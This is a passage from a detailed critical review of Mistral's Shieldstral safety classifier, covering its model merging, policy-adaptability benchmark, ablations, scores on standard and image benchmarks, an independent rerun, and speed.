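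The simplest way to mix two checkpoints is to average each pair of weights. Mistral used spherical linear interpolation, or SLERP, which comes from computer animation, where it produces smooth rotations. It treats each set of weights as an arrow, or vector, and moves along the arc between the two arrows instead of cutting straight across. For vectors a and b of the same length, with an angle θ between them, the result is

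merged = [sin((1 − t)θ) / sin θ] × a + [sin(tθ) / sin θ] × b

where t is the share of b, between 0 and 1.

In a two-dimensional example, the checkpoint with the generated data is the arrow a = (1, 0) and the one without it is b = (0, 1), so the angle between them is 90 degrees. Their merging weights of 0.6 and 0.3 are in a ratio of two to one, so t is one third. The two factors are sin 60° and sin 30°, and the merged arrow is about (0.87, 0.50). It has a length of 1 and points a third of the way from a to b. An ordinary weighted average would be about (0.67, 0.33), with a length of only 0.75. In a neural network, a shorter arrow means smaller weights, which can weaken the signals that pass through the network.

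SLERP combines two checkpoints at a time, so a mixture of three takes two steps. One possible order is to merge the two guard checkpoints first, as in the example, and then merge the result with Ministral 3 Instruct at t = 0.1. A different order would give a slightly different model.

Using SLERP instead of ordinary averaging probably made little difference for Shieldstral. All three checkpoints descend from the same base model, so their arrows should point in nearly the same direction. If two arrows of equal length are 10 degrees apart, their plain average is only about 0.4 per cent shorter than either of them. The choice of checkpoints and their proportions are likely to matter much more.

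Merging also matters for Mistral's claim that the safety score is calibrated. The loss described earlier trains a model to give accurate probabilities, at least for the mix of "yes" and "no" answers in its training data. But merging happens after training, and no loss is applied to the merged model's probabilities. Mistral says that the public-only checkpoint is well calibrated to standard benchmarks, which seems to mean that it separates safe from unsafe content at roughly the same point as the benchmarks do. Its scores could still be too high or too low as probabilities.

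### The taxonomy behind the questions

Shieldstral's training data includes a list of harms that the operator never sees, with 73 lowest-level categories for the generated text and 14 for images. Some of the category names, including "Guns and Illegal Weapons" and "Indiscriminate Weapons", also appear on Llama Guard's lists. A forum that asks "Does this post offer a gun for sale?" is asking a new question about a kind of harm covered in training.

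Mistral claims that the skill of telling similar policies apart "transfers to unseen, user-defined policies". There are good reasons to expect some transfer. The base model learned what words like "invoice", "refund" and "competitor" mean before its guard training, and LoRA changes the model only in limited ways. Guard training mainly has to teach it to apply that knowledge to the question and give a one-word answer. Some training questions also cover topics outside the usual list of harms, such as refusals and everyday photographs.

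But the text in the contrastive pairs is always harmful, so the model only practices telling one harm from another. In its difficult cases, the bank from the earlier examples has to distinguish a reply that explains how a bond fund works from one that recommends buying it. Both are polite, legal and harmless by most standards, and only the recommendation breaks the bank's rule. Practice in telling arson from kidnapping may help a model read questions carefully, but it teaches the model little about where an explanation becomes a recommendation.

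If the model learned to treat "yes" as a sign of harm, it would cause the most problems with rules about harmless content. For example, if an online shop asks whether a reply mentions a competitor, the model could catch hostile mentions but miss friendly ones. An operator who tested only with hostile examples would not notice the problem.

Mistral's practical guide shows the model applying several rules that Mistral wrote, but these examples don't establish whether it can answer new questions. A message with a social security number and a home address scores 0.995 for personal information, and a claim that drinking bleach cures COVID-19 scores 0.991 for unverified medical claims. When Mistral asks whether a chatbot has failed to offer crisis resources to a user in distress, a reply with a helpline number scores 0.018. These results are all correct, but a model that ignored the question and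 looked only for harm might well have given the same answers, because in each case content that breaks the rule also looks harmful and content that follows it looks safe. Even the guide's question about investment advice may not be as new as it seems, since specialised advice is on Llama Guard 4's list and Mistral built its tree from existing lists.

Operators can test for this with messages that are either investment advice or harmful, but not both, such as a polite recommendation of a government bond fund or an abusive message that contains no investment advice. If the model fails on an important rule, the operator can fine-tune it, which the licence permits. A bank could collect pairs of replies about the same product, one that explains it and one that recommends it, and train the model on both with the same question. The bank would lose the convenience of changing that rule without retraining,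 and would have to check its other questions again, because fine-tuning on one rule can shift the scores for all of them.

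## Testing whether it follows unfamiliar rules

Mistral built its own benchmark to test whether Shieldstral can apply rules that were not in its training data. It consists of pairs of harmful texts, and only one text in each pair breaks the rule in the question. A model that only detects harm would do badly on it, although it could pass the examples in Mistral's practical guide.

### How the test works

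Mistral combined earlier taxonomies for training but wrote a new tree of harms by hand for this test. The new tree has 12 top-level categories, 26 middle ones and 52 at the lowest level. According to *Shieldstral*, neighbouring categories must not overlap and must differ in the type of harm, not its severity. Each middle category has exactly two categories below it, so every lowest-level category has a neighbour that an imprecise model could confuse with it.

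Each of the 90 categories has one fixed question for prompts and another for responses. For physical violence in a prompt, the question is "Does this message contain physical violence or assault?" Because the questions are fixed, the test is repeatable but can't measure how much a different wording would change the answer.

To make a pair, a language model rewrites a harmless text in two harmful ways. In one of Mistral's examples, the harmless text is a question about whether people can control gravity with their minds. The first rewrite describes deliberate physical harm, and the second describes a kidnapping. Shieldstral receives each rewrite with the policy question about physical violence, and should answer "yes" to the first and "no" to the second.

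The "no" label for the kidnapping text is debatable. In Mistral's presentation of this example, the question is whether the text describes "any form of deliberate physical harm", and many people would say that dragging someone into a van counts. The label is clearly right only if the text mentions no force.

A second language model checks every item, and Mistral discards those where the label looks wrong or the question doesn't fit. The final test set comes from different language models and starting texts than the training data. To compare versions of Shieldstral during development, Mistral used a separate validation set, which comes from the same language models as the training data.

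### Third place, without reasoning

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20B had the highest F1 on the test set, at 94.1 per cent. The Decoder gives 91.8 for NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 and 91.3 for Shieldstral. Mistral's announcement lists policy adaptability among the areas where Shieldstral "matches or outperforms" open guard models up to seven times its size. That claim is generous, since gpt-oss-safeguard-20B, the only model of that size, is 2.8 points ahead. Nemotron 3.5, which is about the same size as Shieldstral, is also slightly ahead.

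However, both of these models reasoned before answering, and gpt-oss-safeguard also received a written policy for each category. Shieldstral came close to them with a short question and a single output token. The 0.5-point difference from Nemotron 3.5 may be due to chance. Mistral's list of benchmarks gives the size of each public test set but leaves this one out, so nobody outside the company can calculate the margin of error.

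### Strong and weak categories

The averages hide large differences between categories. The table gives F1 in per cent for the four tested models that Mistral classes as adaptive.

| Category | Level | Nemotron 3.5 | ShieldGemma 9B | gpt-oss-safeguard-20B | Shieldstral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piracy | Lowest | 89.6 | 95.3 | 99.6 | 98.2 |
| Terrorism | Lowest | 92.0 | 86.4 | 91.0 | 95.3 |
| Erotic content | Lowest | 65.3 | 39.2 | 96.4 | 94.2 |
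| Attacks on groups | Middle | 94.2 | 67.3 | 65.0 | 93.9 |
| Physical violence | Lowest | 93.3 | 93.6 | 93.4 | 87.8 |
| Kidnapping | Lowest | 88.8 | 95.5 | 94.3 | 83.0 |
| State security | Middle | 90.9 | 69.0 | 91.1 | 74.4 |
| Mass violence | Middle | 82.3 | 37.4 | 81.9 | 72.6 |

Shieldstral does very well on some narrow subjects, including animal cruelty (98.6) and piracy. Its result on erotic content is impressive because two of the other models often failed to separate that category from its neighbour, pornography. It is weaker on identity deception (77.9) and on the two kinds of direct violence, physical violence and kidnapping.

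Each middle category has its own question, so its score is not an average of the scores for the two categories below it. Shieldstral scores 90.8 on genocide and 91.9 on violent threats, but only 72.6 on mass violence, the category that contains both. It also scores lower on state security than on the two categories within it, espionage (92.2) and terrorism (95.3).

Mistral's tree may be part of the problem. Most people wouldn't call a threat against one person mass violence, so a model that takes the question literally could answer "no" where Mistral expects "yes". If so, operators should avoid broad terms that don't plainly cover everything they want to include. A broad question can still work when its meaning is obvious, as with drug crimes, where Shieldstral scores 97.8.

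Some of the scores may also rest on very few texts. After the checks, the middle category for crimes against physical property had only one item left, and Mistral omitted its scores.

### An older model does surprisingly well

ShieldGemma-9B had far less safety training than Shieldstral, and its average F1 on Mistral's ordinary text benchmarks is 54.7 per cent, according to The Decoder. But it beats Shieldstral on physical violence (93.6 against 87.8) and by a wider margin on kidnapping. It also scores higher in at least five of the 12 top-level categories, including cybercrime (97.2 against 95.4) and privacy (96.7 against 93.3).

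ShieldGemma is much less dependable, with scores of 37.4 on mass violence, 39.2 on erotic content and 52.8 on child grooming. Some of these failures may come from the threshold, because Mistral used 0.5 for every question and ShieldGemma's output scores may be too low for some of them. An operator adding a new rule would have no warning of this, so Shieldstral's steadier results are an advantage.

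ShieldGemma's successes make the benchmark look less demanding. ShieldGemma was trained on six types of harm, which did not include privacy or cybercrime. If it can still answer most questions about them correctly, much of that ability probably comes from the general-purpose language model it is built on, which could already recognize hacking. Shieldstral is also built on such a model. To measure what its 54 million training examples added, Mistral would need to run an ordinary chat model of the same size on the same questions, but its comparison includes only guard models.

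### What each stage of training added

Mistral did compare several stages of Shieldstral's own training, using the validation set. All figures are in per cent.

| Version | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, no safety training | 37.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Trained on public data | 62.7 | 90.8 | 46.0 | 61.1 |
| Trained on public and generated data | 77.6 | 75.9 | 95.0 | 84.4 |
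| Merged model | 86.1 | 92.0 | 85.7 | 88.7 |

The generated data are the rewritten texts with contrasting questions, and the merged model is the version that Mistral released. *Shieldstral* interprets the table as a steady improvement, in which the public data alone raised the model's score from 0 to 61.1 on rules it had never seen, and the generated data added another 23.3 points. The paper concludes that the gains reflect "genuine policy-adaptive generalisation rather than memorisation".

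The base model's initial score of zero is not very informative, because the model has learned to continue text but not to follow instructions, and it never answered "yes". Ministral 3 Instruct, which was trained to follow instructions, would be a fairer starting point. Mixing 10 per cent of Ministral 3 Instruct into the public-data version raised its F1 from 61.1 to 65.3 without further safety training, which suggests that instruction-following matters here.

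### The missing baseline

The table also needs a comparison with a model that answers "yes" every time. Such a model is useless, but it can get a high F1 if most of the right answers are "yes". Mistral doesn't report the share of "yes" items or this baseline's score, but both can be calculated from the figures it does publish.

Let π be the share of validation items whose right answer is "yes". The base model always answered "no", so its accuracy is simply the share of "no" items:

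1 − π = 0.378, so π = 0.622

For the other versions, let a be accuracy, p precision and r recall. A model can make two kinds of mistake. The "yes" items it misses make up a share π(1 − r) of the whole set. It correctly flags a share πr, and for each correct flag there are (1 − p)/p false alarms. Adding the two kinds of mistake gives

1 − a = π(1 − r) + πr(1 − p)/p

and therefore

π = (1 − a) / [(1 − r) + r(1 − p)/p]

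For the public-data version, the estimated share of "yes" items is 0.373 / (0.540 + 0.047), or about 0.636. It is 0.637 for the version with generated data and 0.639 for the merged model. The base model's figure is slightly lower, and rounding can't explain the difference, but all four are between 62 and 64 per cent.

A model that always answers "yes" has a recall of 1 and a precision of π, so

F1 = 2π / (1 + π)

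which comes to between 76.7 and 78.0 per cent. The public-data version's 61.1 is thus about 16 points worse than answering "yes" without reading anything. The 84.4 for the version with generated data is only six to eight points better, and the merged model's 88.7 about 11 points better.

The public-data version did learn something. When it flagged a text, it was right 90.8 per cent of the time, compared with 62 to 64 per cent for the useless model. But it answered "yes" too rarely and missed more than half the violations, which lowers F1 sharply when most of the right answers are "yes". An F1 of 61.1 is still poor evidence that a model can apply new rules, at least at a threshold of 0.5.

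### More "yes" answers or better judgement?

The generated data raised recall from 46.0 to 95.0 per cent, but also lowered precision. The false-positive rate shows the cost more clearly:

false-positive rate = πr(1 − p) / [p(1 − π)]

The average of recall and the share of "no" items that the model gets right is often called balanced accuracy. A model that always answers "yes" or always answers "no" scores 50 per cent on it.

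| Version | Recall | False-positive rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| Public data | 46 | 8 | 69 |
| Public and generated data | 95 | 53 | 71 |
| Merged model | 86 | 13 | 86 |

On this measure, the generated data added only about two points. The model trained on that data wrongly flagged 53 per cent of the texts that contained a different harm, a mistake the contrastive pairs were supposed to prevent. Most of the 23.3-point rise in F1 therefore came from the model answering "yes" more often.

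The large improvement came with merging two checkpoints. One may have produced too many "no" answers and the other too many "yes" answers, so that merging them balanced out these biases. In that case, Mistral could have got much the same result by changing the threshold of either one.

A rough calculation suggests that merging did more than that. Suppose that the logit differences for "yes" items and for "no" items form two bell curves of equal width. The distance between their centres, measured in standard deviations, is

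d = Φ⁻¹(recall) − Φ⁻¹(false-positive rate)

where Φ⁻¹ turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve. Moving the threshold changes both rates but leaves d alone. The distance is about 1.3 for the public-data version, 1.6 with the generated data and 2.2 for the merged model. If the assumption about the curves is roughly right, the merged model really does separate the two groups better. Mistral could settle the matter by publishing the area under the precision-recall curve.

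The generated data still seem necessary, because merging the public-data version with the instruct model alone left F1 at 65.3. But the merge contributed more to adaptability than the Decoder suggests in describing the generated data as the main driver.

### Does the same problem affect the test set?

The headline score of 91.3 comes from the test set, which may have a different balance of "yes" and "no" items. Mistral made the pairs to balance the two, and the useless model would score 66.7 if their numbers were equal. But the checks could have removed more of one kind than the other, as perhaps happened in the validation set.

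The test set is probably close to balanced in its top-level categories, judging by the results of the fixed-category models. Qwen3Guard cannot answer Mistral's question and can only classify a text as harmful or not by its own standards. Its F1 on most of these categories is between 62.6 and 73.7, which is about what a model would get by flagging nearly everything in a balanced set.

Some of the narrow categories may be different. WildGuard, which also judges only whether a text is harmful, scores 88.9 on hacking. If it got that score by flagging every text, about 80 per cent of the right answers in that category must be "yes", but it may instead have left many of the neighbouring malware texts unflagged. Shieldstral's 93.7 on hacking is less impressive beside WildGuard's score than on its own, and scores for different categories are hard to compare.

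The overall result is stronger evidence than the ablations. Shieldstral scores 91.3, far above the useless model's score whether 50 or 64 per cent of the items are "yes" items. It clearly uses the question to decide which harmful texts to flag.

### How unfamiliar the rules are

Mistral's main argument that the model generalises is that no lowest-level category in the test matches one in training exactly. The two trees often divide the same area differently:

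| Area | Training categories | Test categories |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Guns and illegal weapons; indiscriminate weapons | Conventional weapons; weapons of mass destruction |
| Sexual content | Sexual content; sexually explicit content; sex crimes | Pornography; erotic content; sexual assault; sexual harassment |
| Hate | 15 categories, including hate speech, insults and toxicity | Hate speech; discrimination; bullying; personal attacks |
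| Privacy | Privacy violation; personal information | Disclosure of personal data; publishing someone's private details (doxxing); trade secrets; identity theft |

This rules out the simplest explanation, that the model memorised category names. The change of language models also makes it unlikely that Shieldstral only learned patterns in one generator's text, since its score should then have dropped on the test set. F1 instead rose from 88.7 on the validation set to 91.3. If the test set has equal numbers of "yes" and "no" items, the rise is larger, because the merged model's validation results would correspond to an F1 of only about 86 at that balance. The test texts could be easier, which might explain the rise.

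But the new names are often just synonyms. "Indiscriminate weapons" and "weapons of mass destruction" mean nearly the same thing, and a language model has learned this before any safety training. Mistral says that ten of the 12 top-level categories have counterparts in training, but its own comparison of the trees matches all 12 to training categories. The test's separate top-level categories for property crime, cybercrime and drug crimes all fall under the single training category for crime, which covers drugs, fraud and hacking.

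The benchmark is therefore good evidence that Shieldstral can handle new distinctions within familiar kinds of harm. It gives an operator some reason to expect that the model can separate erotic writing from pornography. It is much weaker evidence that Shieldstral can handle subjects absent from its training data.

The ablations also use validation and training texts from the same generators, which can inflate the results. A similar experiment with another guard model shows this effect. *UniGuard* (2026) added safety policies from the training part of PolicyGuardBench, a benchmark, to a model with 0.6 billion parameters. The model's score on the test part rose from 64.78 to 70.26, but its scores on two other benchmarks rose only slightly. Some of the 23.3 points that Mistral attributes to its generated data could likewise be a gain limited to texts similar to the training data.

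### Texts and questions that are too tidy

The instructions for writing the pairs make the test easier than real moderation. When the language model writes the text that should get a "no", it must avoid all terms related to the category in the question. For example, a kidnapping text paired with the question about violence should contain no words about violence. A model being tested could then answer many items correctly by checking whether the text and the question are about the same subject.

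Real messages are rarely so easy to separate. Someone who threatens a kidnapping may well threaten a beating too, and an operator with different procedures for the two would want a "yes" to both questions. Many real disputes also concern a text that is on the subject but may not break the rule, such as a news report about an assault. Mistral's pairs include harmful texts about the wrong subject but no harmless texts of this kind.

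The checking step probably removes borderline cases, as the training data filter does, so the test leaves out many of the texts where a guard model's judgement matters most.

The questions are also short and have no exceptions, whereas platforms tend to write longer rules. For example, Bluesky's label for rude content, one of the real policies examined in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), applies only when the rudeness has no constructive purpose. gpt-oss-safeguard-20B scores 94.1 on Mistral's benchmark, but OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* gives it an accuracy of 43.6 per cent on an internal test with several policies. Accuracy across several policies is not comparable with F1 on single questions, but the results suggest that the two kinds of task can be very different, and 94.1 clearly doesn't mean that the model has almost mastered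 written policies.

### An unfair comparison

Six of the nine other models in the adaptability test have fixed categories, and most of those six can't give an answer specific to the question asked. WildGuard can correctly classify a text about a kidnapping as harmful, but Mistral's scoring counts this as an error if the question is about assault. If every text were harmful and "yes" were the correct answer to half the questions, a perfect detector of harm would get an F1 of 66.7, the same as a model that always answers "yes".

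Llama Guard 4 scores 89.2 on hate speech, which is on its own list, but 1.0 on personal attacks and 0.0 on kidnapping. The two low scores show how badly its categories fit Mistral's questions. Llama Guard 4 may still flag some kidnapping plots, because its list covers violent crimes.

It is fairer to compare Shieldstral with the other three adaptive models. On average, it is behind two of them. The third, ShieldGemma, beats it in many categories but fails badly in others.

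### Designs that would test more

Two studies of image guard models, both published before Shieldstral's release, use stricter designs. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) uses five safety policies with different lists of harms, training a model under one policy and testing it under others it has not seen. Any drop in the model's score directly measures how much it depends on familiar rules.

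*PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) tests models on the policy families used in training and, separately, on policy definitions held back from training. It also measures how often a model answers correctly under both of two policies that require opposite verdicts on the same image. This measure is closer to Mistral's argument for runtime rules than Mistral's own benchmark is, since that benchmark changes the text while keeping the question the same, and has no images.

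Mistral could run a similar experiment with its own data. For example, it could remove everything about the environment and animals from the training set, retrain the model, and measure how far the scores for pollution and poaching fall. A small drop would be much better evidence of generalisation than a difference in category names.

Even that would test only for harms, and all 52 of the benchmark's lowest-level categories are also harms. None resembles the bank's rule on investments. Testing rules like that would require pairs in which both texts are harmless.

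## Results on standard benchmarks and in outside tests

Most tests of guard models contain prompts or responses that the test's makers labelled harmful or harmless by their own standard, and a model does well if its answers match their labels. These tests don't supply a rule, but Shieldstral can be tested on them with a broad question like "Is this prompt unsafe?" *Shieldstral* reports averages on text that are about as good as those of the best models built around a fixed list of harms, although a model built to accept any rule could easily do worse on such tests.

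| Model | Average F1 on text (per cent) | Where its policy comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Shieldstral | 84.9 | The operator |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20B | 84.9 | The operator |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 84.0 | Built-in categories |
| Nemotron 3.5 | 83.3 | Built-in categories in this test |
| Llama Guard 4 | 69.1 | Built-in categories |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 54.7 | The operator |

These models also differ in their training data and underlying language models, so the table can't show how much accuracy is lost by giving up fixed categories. The closest to a controlled comparison is between Mistral's own checkpoints. On a validation set from Aegis 2.0, NVIDIA's safety dataset, the checkpoint trained only on public data had an F1 of 88.5 per cent. Adding the generated data lowered this to 87.1, and merging raised it to 88.0. All three versions answer questions, so the half-point difference between the first and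 the merged version reflects only the effect of training for finer distinctions, and it is small enough to be chance.

### What the tests contain

The text average covers 13 benchmarks, several of which have separate scores for prompts and responses. They include ToxicChat, which contains chatbot requests; BeaverTails, which contains responses; PolyGuard, which covers 17 languages; and RTP-LX, a collection of toxic text in 28 languages. Unlike the Bluesky benchmark, none of the 13 uses a platform's own written rules.

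Some of the tests can't reveal false alarms. All the prompts in HarmBench and SimpleSafetyTests are harmful, so a model that always answered "yes" would score 100. Shieldstral's 99.4 on HarmBench prompts therefore shows only that it misses very few of them. RTP-LX's responses are nearly as one-sided. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026) reports only 26 harmless items in its set of 999 English responses, so always answering "yes" to those would give an F1 of about 98.7. On RTP-LX responses across all languages, Shieldstral scores 93.5 and the best model in Mistral's table scores 95.9. If the other languages have a similar mix, both models do worse than they would by always answering "yes".

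The average also seems to give each test equal weight, whatever its size. SimpleSafetyTests has 100 prompts and ToxicChat has 2,853.

### Wins and losses

Mistral's model card lists 15 separate text scores for six models, and Shieldstral comes first in four of them. The table gives those four and some of the others, in per cent.

| Test | Shieldstral | Best other model |
|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 84.1 | 79.8 (gpt-oss-safeguard) |
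| Aegis 2.0 responses | 87.2 | 86.2 (Qwen3Guard) |
| PolyGuard prompts | 84.6 | 84.3 (Qwen3Guard) |
| HarmBench prompts | 99.4 | 99.3 (Qwen3Guard) |
| WildGuardTest prompts | 88.1 | 88.2 (Qwen3Guard) |
| BeaverTails | 85.0 | 85.9 (Qwen3Guard) |
| OpenAI Moderation | 81.4 | 84.0 (gpt-oss-safeguard) |
| RTP-LX prompts | 70.3 | 86.1 (Nemotron 3.5) |

Shieldstral and gpt-oss-safeguard tie on average, but their scores differ widely on some tests. Shieldstral is 12 points ahead on Aegis 2.0 responses and 13.6 points behind on RTP-LX prompts. For an operator choosing between the two, the result on the test closest to its own traffic is more useful than the average.

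Many of the other gaps are too small to mean much. OpenAI's moderation set has 1,680 messages, of which about 520 are harmful. If a model catches 80 per cent of those, the 95 per cent margin of error on its recall is

1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 520) ≈ 3.4 percentage points

Shieldstral's 2.6-point deficit on this set could therefore be due to chance. Both models judged the same messages, so comparing their mistakes message by message could detect a smaller difference, but this requires the individual verdicts, not just the totals.

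Scoring conventions can affect results as much as chance does. Mistral averages Qwen3Guard's results over its strict and loose modes, whereas *StepGuard* (2026), which tests guard models on the actions of AI agents, tries both modes and reports the better result. By the Qwen team's figures, using the better mode would add about 7 points to Qwen3Guard's score on ToxicChat and nearly 8 on the original Aegis set. Those two changes alone would raise its average across the 18 text scores in Mistral's evaluation by about 0.8 points, almost all of Shieldstral's 0.9-point lead.

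That would favor Qwen3Guard, because an operator has to choose a mode before seeing the right answers. Shieldstral would also score higher if Mistral could pick the best threshold for each test. Still, an average that depends on the choice of mode can't show which model is better.

### Languages

Shieldstral's weak result on RTP-LX prompts is mostly a language problem. *Shieldstral* breaks down the combined PolyGuard and RTP-LX results by language, and the table gives the F1 scores for prompts, in per cent.

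| Language | Shieldstral | gpt-oss-safeguard-20B | Nemotron 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 91.4 | 87.7 | 88.7 |
| Spanish | 86.8 | 87.2 | 85.5 |
| Chinese | 83.5 | 87.4 | 87.7 |
| Arabic | 77.9 | 83.9 | 83.1 |
| Indonesian | 55.5 | 78.5 | 77.0 |
| Languages not listed separately | 68.7 | 82.3 | 83.7 |

Shieldstral is ahead of both models in English. It is well behind them in Arabic, one of its 12 supported languages, and far behind in Indonesian, which it does not support. The last row probably mixes supported languages such as German with unsupported ones, so an operator can learn little from it about German alone.

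The pattern differs for responses, where Shieldstral scores 94.1 in Indonesian and 88.4 in English. The gap is probably due to the test data rather than a better reading of Indonesian. The Indonesian items come only from RTP-LX, where nearly every response is harmful, while the English items also come from PolyGuard.

An F1 of 55.5 could mean that the model doesn't detect harm in Indonesian, or that it does but scores it below 0.5. A lower threshold would help only in the second case. An operator with Indonesian users could check which it is by looking at the scores of a few hundred labelled prompts. Machine translation into English might work better, though it would take extra time and lose some slang.

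### Refusals and images

On refusal detection, gpt-oss-safeguard beats Shieldstral in all three of Mistral's tests, scoring 93.9 against 90.3 on WildGuardTest, 94.9 against 94.6 on XSTest, and 92.3 against 89.5 on PolyGuard. eesel AI's *Shieldstral review* gives the averages from Mistral's chart as 93.7 for gpt-oss-safeguard and 91.5 for Shieldstral. WildGuard, a 2024 model, also beats Shieldstral on PolyGuard, by 0.1 points. Any of these models would probably be good enough for an operator who only wants a rough estimate of how often its assistant refuses.

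Shieldstral performs best on images, where its F1 score averages 83.8 per cent. The next-best model, OmniGuard, has 7 billion parameters and averages 77.6 per cent.

| Test | Images | Shieldstral | OmniGuard | LlavaGuard 7B | Nemotron 3.5 | Llama Guard 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLGuard | 1,000 | 97.7 | 88.5 | 69.5 | 84.2 | 59.9 |
| UnsafeBench | 2,037 | 81.8 | 72.6 | 63.9 | 67.7 | 30.8 |
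| LlavaGuard | 720 | 72.0 | 71.7 | 81.4 | 70.0 | 21.9 |

Shieldstral leads by 9.2 points on both VLGuard and UnsafeBench, and chance or scoring is much less likely to explain these leads than its leads on text. On the LlavaGuard test, it loses by 9.4 points to the model whose developers made the test. Llama Guard and OpenAI's service each had the same advantage on their own developers' tests in 2023. Some of the LlavaGuard images were no longer available, so Mistral scored the models on the rest.

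The comparison favors Shieldstral on tests that consist only of images. Llama Guard 4 and Nemotron 3.5 are designed to take a conversation as input, and *Shieldstral* acknowledges that this makes them less effective on such tests. Their low scores don't show how well they would classify an image that a user sends to a chatbot with a question.

### HiveTraceLab's rerun

Before Shieldstral came out, Artificial Analysis worked with NVIDIA on *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, which says there is no common standard for evaluating guard models. Tests of the same models by someone other than Mistral are therefore useful. The main outside test so far is from HiveTraceLab, which ran 35 guard models on text in September 2026. HiveTraceLab makes a competing guard model, HiveTraceGuard-Pro, with 0.6 billion parameters.

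Oblakov and colleagues sorted 44 datasets into 19 groups and ranked the models by the geometric mean of their group scores. Shieldstral came fourth with 0.742, just behind HiveTraceGuard-Pro with 0.743. That gap is too small to rank one above the other, since each model had only one run, and retraining HiveTraceGuard-Pro from different random starting points moved its score on one test by about 0.011. Three of the groups were HiveTraceLab's own test sets. On the 16 public groups, Shieldstral was still fourth, with 0.728, and HiveTraceGuard-Pro dropped below it to 0.715.

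YuFeng-XGuard 8B and SingGuard 2B, which both accept rules at runtime, came first and second in both rankings. Qwen3Guard 8B, which has built-in categories, came sixth in the full ranking. Runtime rules therefore don't seem to reduce accuracy on ordinary tests, at least for models that also have a lot of ordinary safety training. The rerun had no images and didn't include gpt-oss-safeguard, so it can't confirm Shieldstral's tie with that model.

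SingGuard's 4-billion-parameter version ranked oddly low, scoring 0.634 against 0.755 for the version half its size. The larger model may be worse, or the software that connected it to the tests may not have suited it. Oblakov and colleagues warn that an unexpectedly low score may come from this software or from the benchmark.

On Aegis 2.0 prompts, HiveTraceLab's rerun gave Shieldstral an F1 of 0.85, close to Mistral's 0.862. On responses, Shieldstral scored 0.81 instead of 0.872, and fell from first place in Mistral's table to eighth of the 15 models HiveTraceLab compared in detail. Nemotron 3.5 scored about 0.85 in both tests. HiveTraceLab showed the models each response without the prompt that led to it, which may have hurt Shieldstral more than the others. If so, operators have a good reason to include the prompt when they ask Shieldstral about a response.

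### Why the ToxicChat scores fell

The results differ most on ToxicChat, where Shieldstral's F1 drops from 84.1 per cent to 61 per cent. But the other models that were in both tests drop by similar amounts.

| Model | Mistral (per cent) | HiveTraceLab (per cent) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shieldstral | 84.1 | 61 | −23 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 75.6 | 58 | −18 |
| Nemotron 3.5 | 72.2 | 49 | −23 |
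| Llama Guard 4 | 51.0 | 26 | −25 |

The order of the models doesn't change, and Shieldstral's 0.61 is the highest of the 15, so the cause is probably the test rather than a flaw in Shieldstral that Mistral overlooked.

One known difference is that Mistral lists 2,853 messages, while HiveTraceLab scored 5,083. If the extra messages are mostly harmless, they would lower F1 even if the error rates were the same.

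This can't be the whole explanation, though, because recall must have fallen too. Oblakov and colleagues also publish the harmonic mean of recall and the share of harmless messages let through, which is 0.732 for Shieldstral. From the figures for their own model, one can work out that roughly 8 per cent of the messages in their set are harmful. Together with the F1 of 0.61, this means that Shieldstral caught about 59 per cent of the harmful messages and flagged about 3 per cent of the harmless ones. In Mistral's test, its recall must have been higher. Even with no false alarms at all, a model with recall r has

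F1 = 2r / (1 + r)

so an F1 of 84.1 per cent requires a recall of at least 72.6 per cent. Adding harmless messages can't make a model miss harmful ones. The two tests may count different messages as harmful, or use different questions and instructions. The first seems more likely, because all four models did worse and each had its own prompt format.

Wrong labels also distort scores more in a set like this. Suppose that 80 of 1,000 messages are harmful and that 5 per cent of the labels are wrong in each group. Four harmful messages are then labelled harmless, and 46 harmless messages are labelled harmful. A guard model that made no mistakes would seem to raise four false alarms and miss 46 violations, and its F1 would be about 75 per cent. In a set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless messages, the same error rate would lower its F1 by only about five points.

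The top four models in Mistral's text average are within 1.6 points of each other, while using a different version of one test changed every model's score by 18 points or more. Such changes may reorder the top four, but the lead over Llama Guard 4 is large enough to remain.

### False alarms in the rerun

HiveTraceLab's results also suggest that Shieldstral is too cautious with some harmless prompts. One of the public groups, OR-Bench, combines harmful prompts with harmless ones that sound dangerous. Shieldstral scored 0.377 on this group, the harmonic mean of its scores on the two parts. If it caught every harmful prompt, this score means it flagged about 77 per cent of the harmless ones. The median model flagged 58 per cent, and YuFeng-XGuard 8B, which scored 0.870, flagged at most about 23 per cent.

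This one group had a large effect on the ranking because a single low score can sharply reduce a geometric mean. Shieldstral would have come first overall if it had matched YuFeng-XGuard's result on OR-Bench and kept its other scores. Shieldstral did well on XSTest, which has similar prompts, with a group score of 0.922, so false alarms on one set of tricky prompts are evidently a poor guide to false alarms on another.

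The wording of the request may partly explain the false alarms. The example on Mistral's model card includes an instruction to be strict and apply a low tolerance. If HiveTraceLab used that instruction, a more lenient one or a higher threshold might have prevented many of the false alarms, but with somewhat lower recall.

False alarms are also a problem on HiveTraceLab's own Russian test, which has 4,234 harmless requests and 345 harmful ones, all in ordinary spelling. Shieldstral missed 13 per cent of the harmful requests and flagged about 4 per cent of the harmless ones, for an F1 of 0.72. That is about 300 correct flags and nearly 190 false alarms, so almost four in ten flags were wrong.

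### Speed

Shieldstral remained fast in the rerun. Oblakov and colleagues measured the median time per request with the server handling one request at a time.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Median time (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| HiveTraceGuard-Pro | 0.6 | 14.3 |
| Shieldstral | 3 | 14.7 |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 0.6 | 37.2 |
| Nemotron 3.5 | 4 | 54.9 |
| YuFeng-XGuard 8B | 8 | 71.8 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 12 | 86.2 |
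| Qwen3Guard 8B | 8 | 152.7 |

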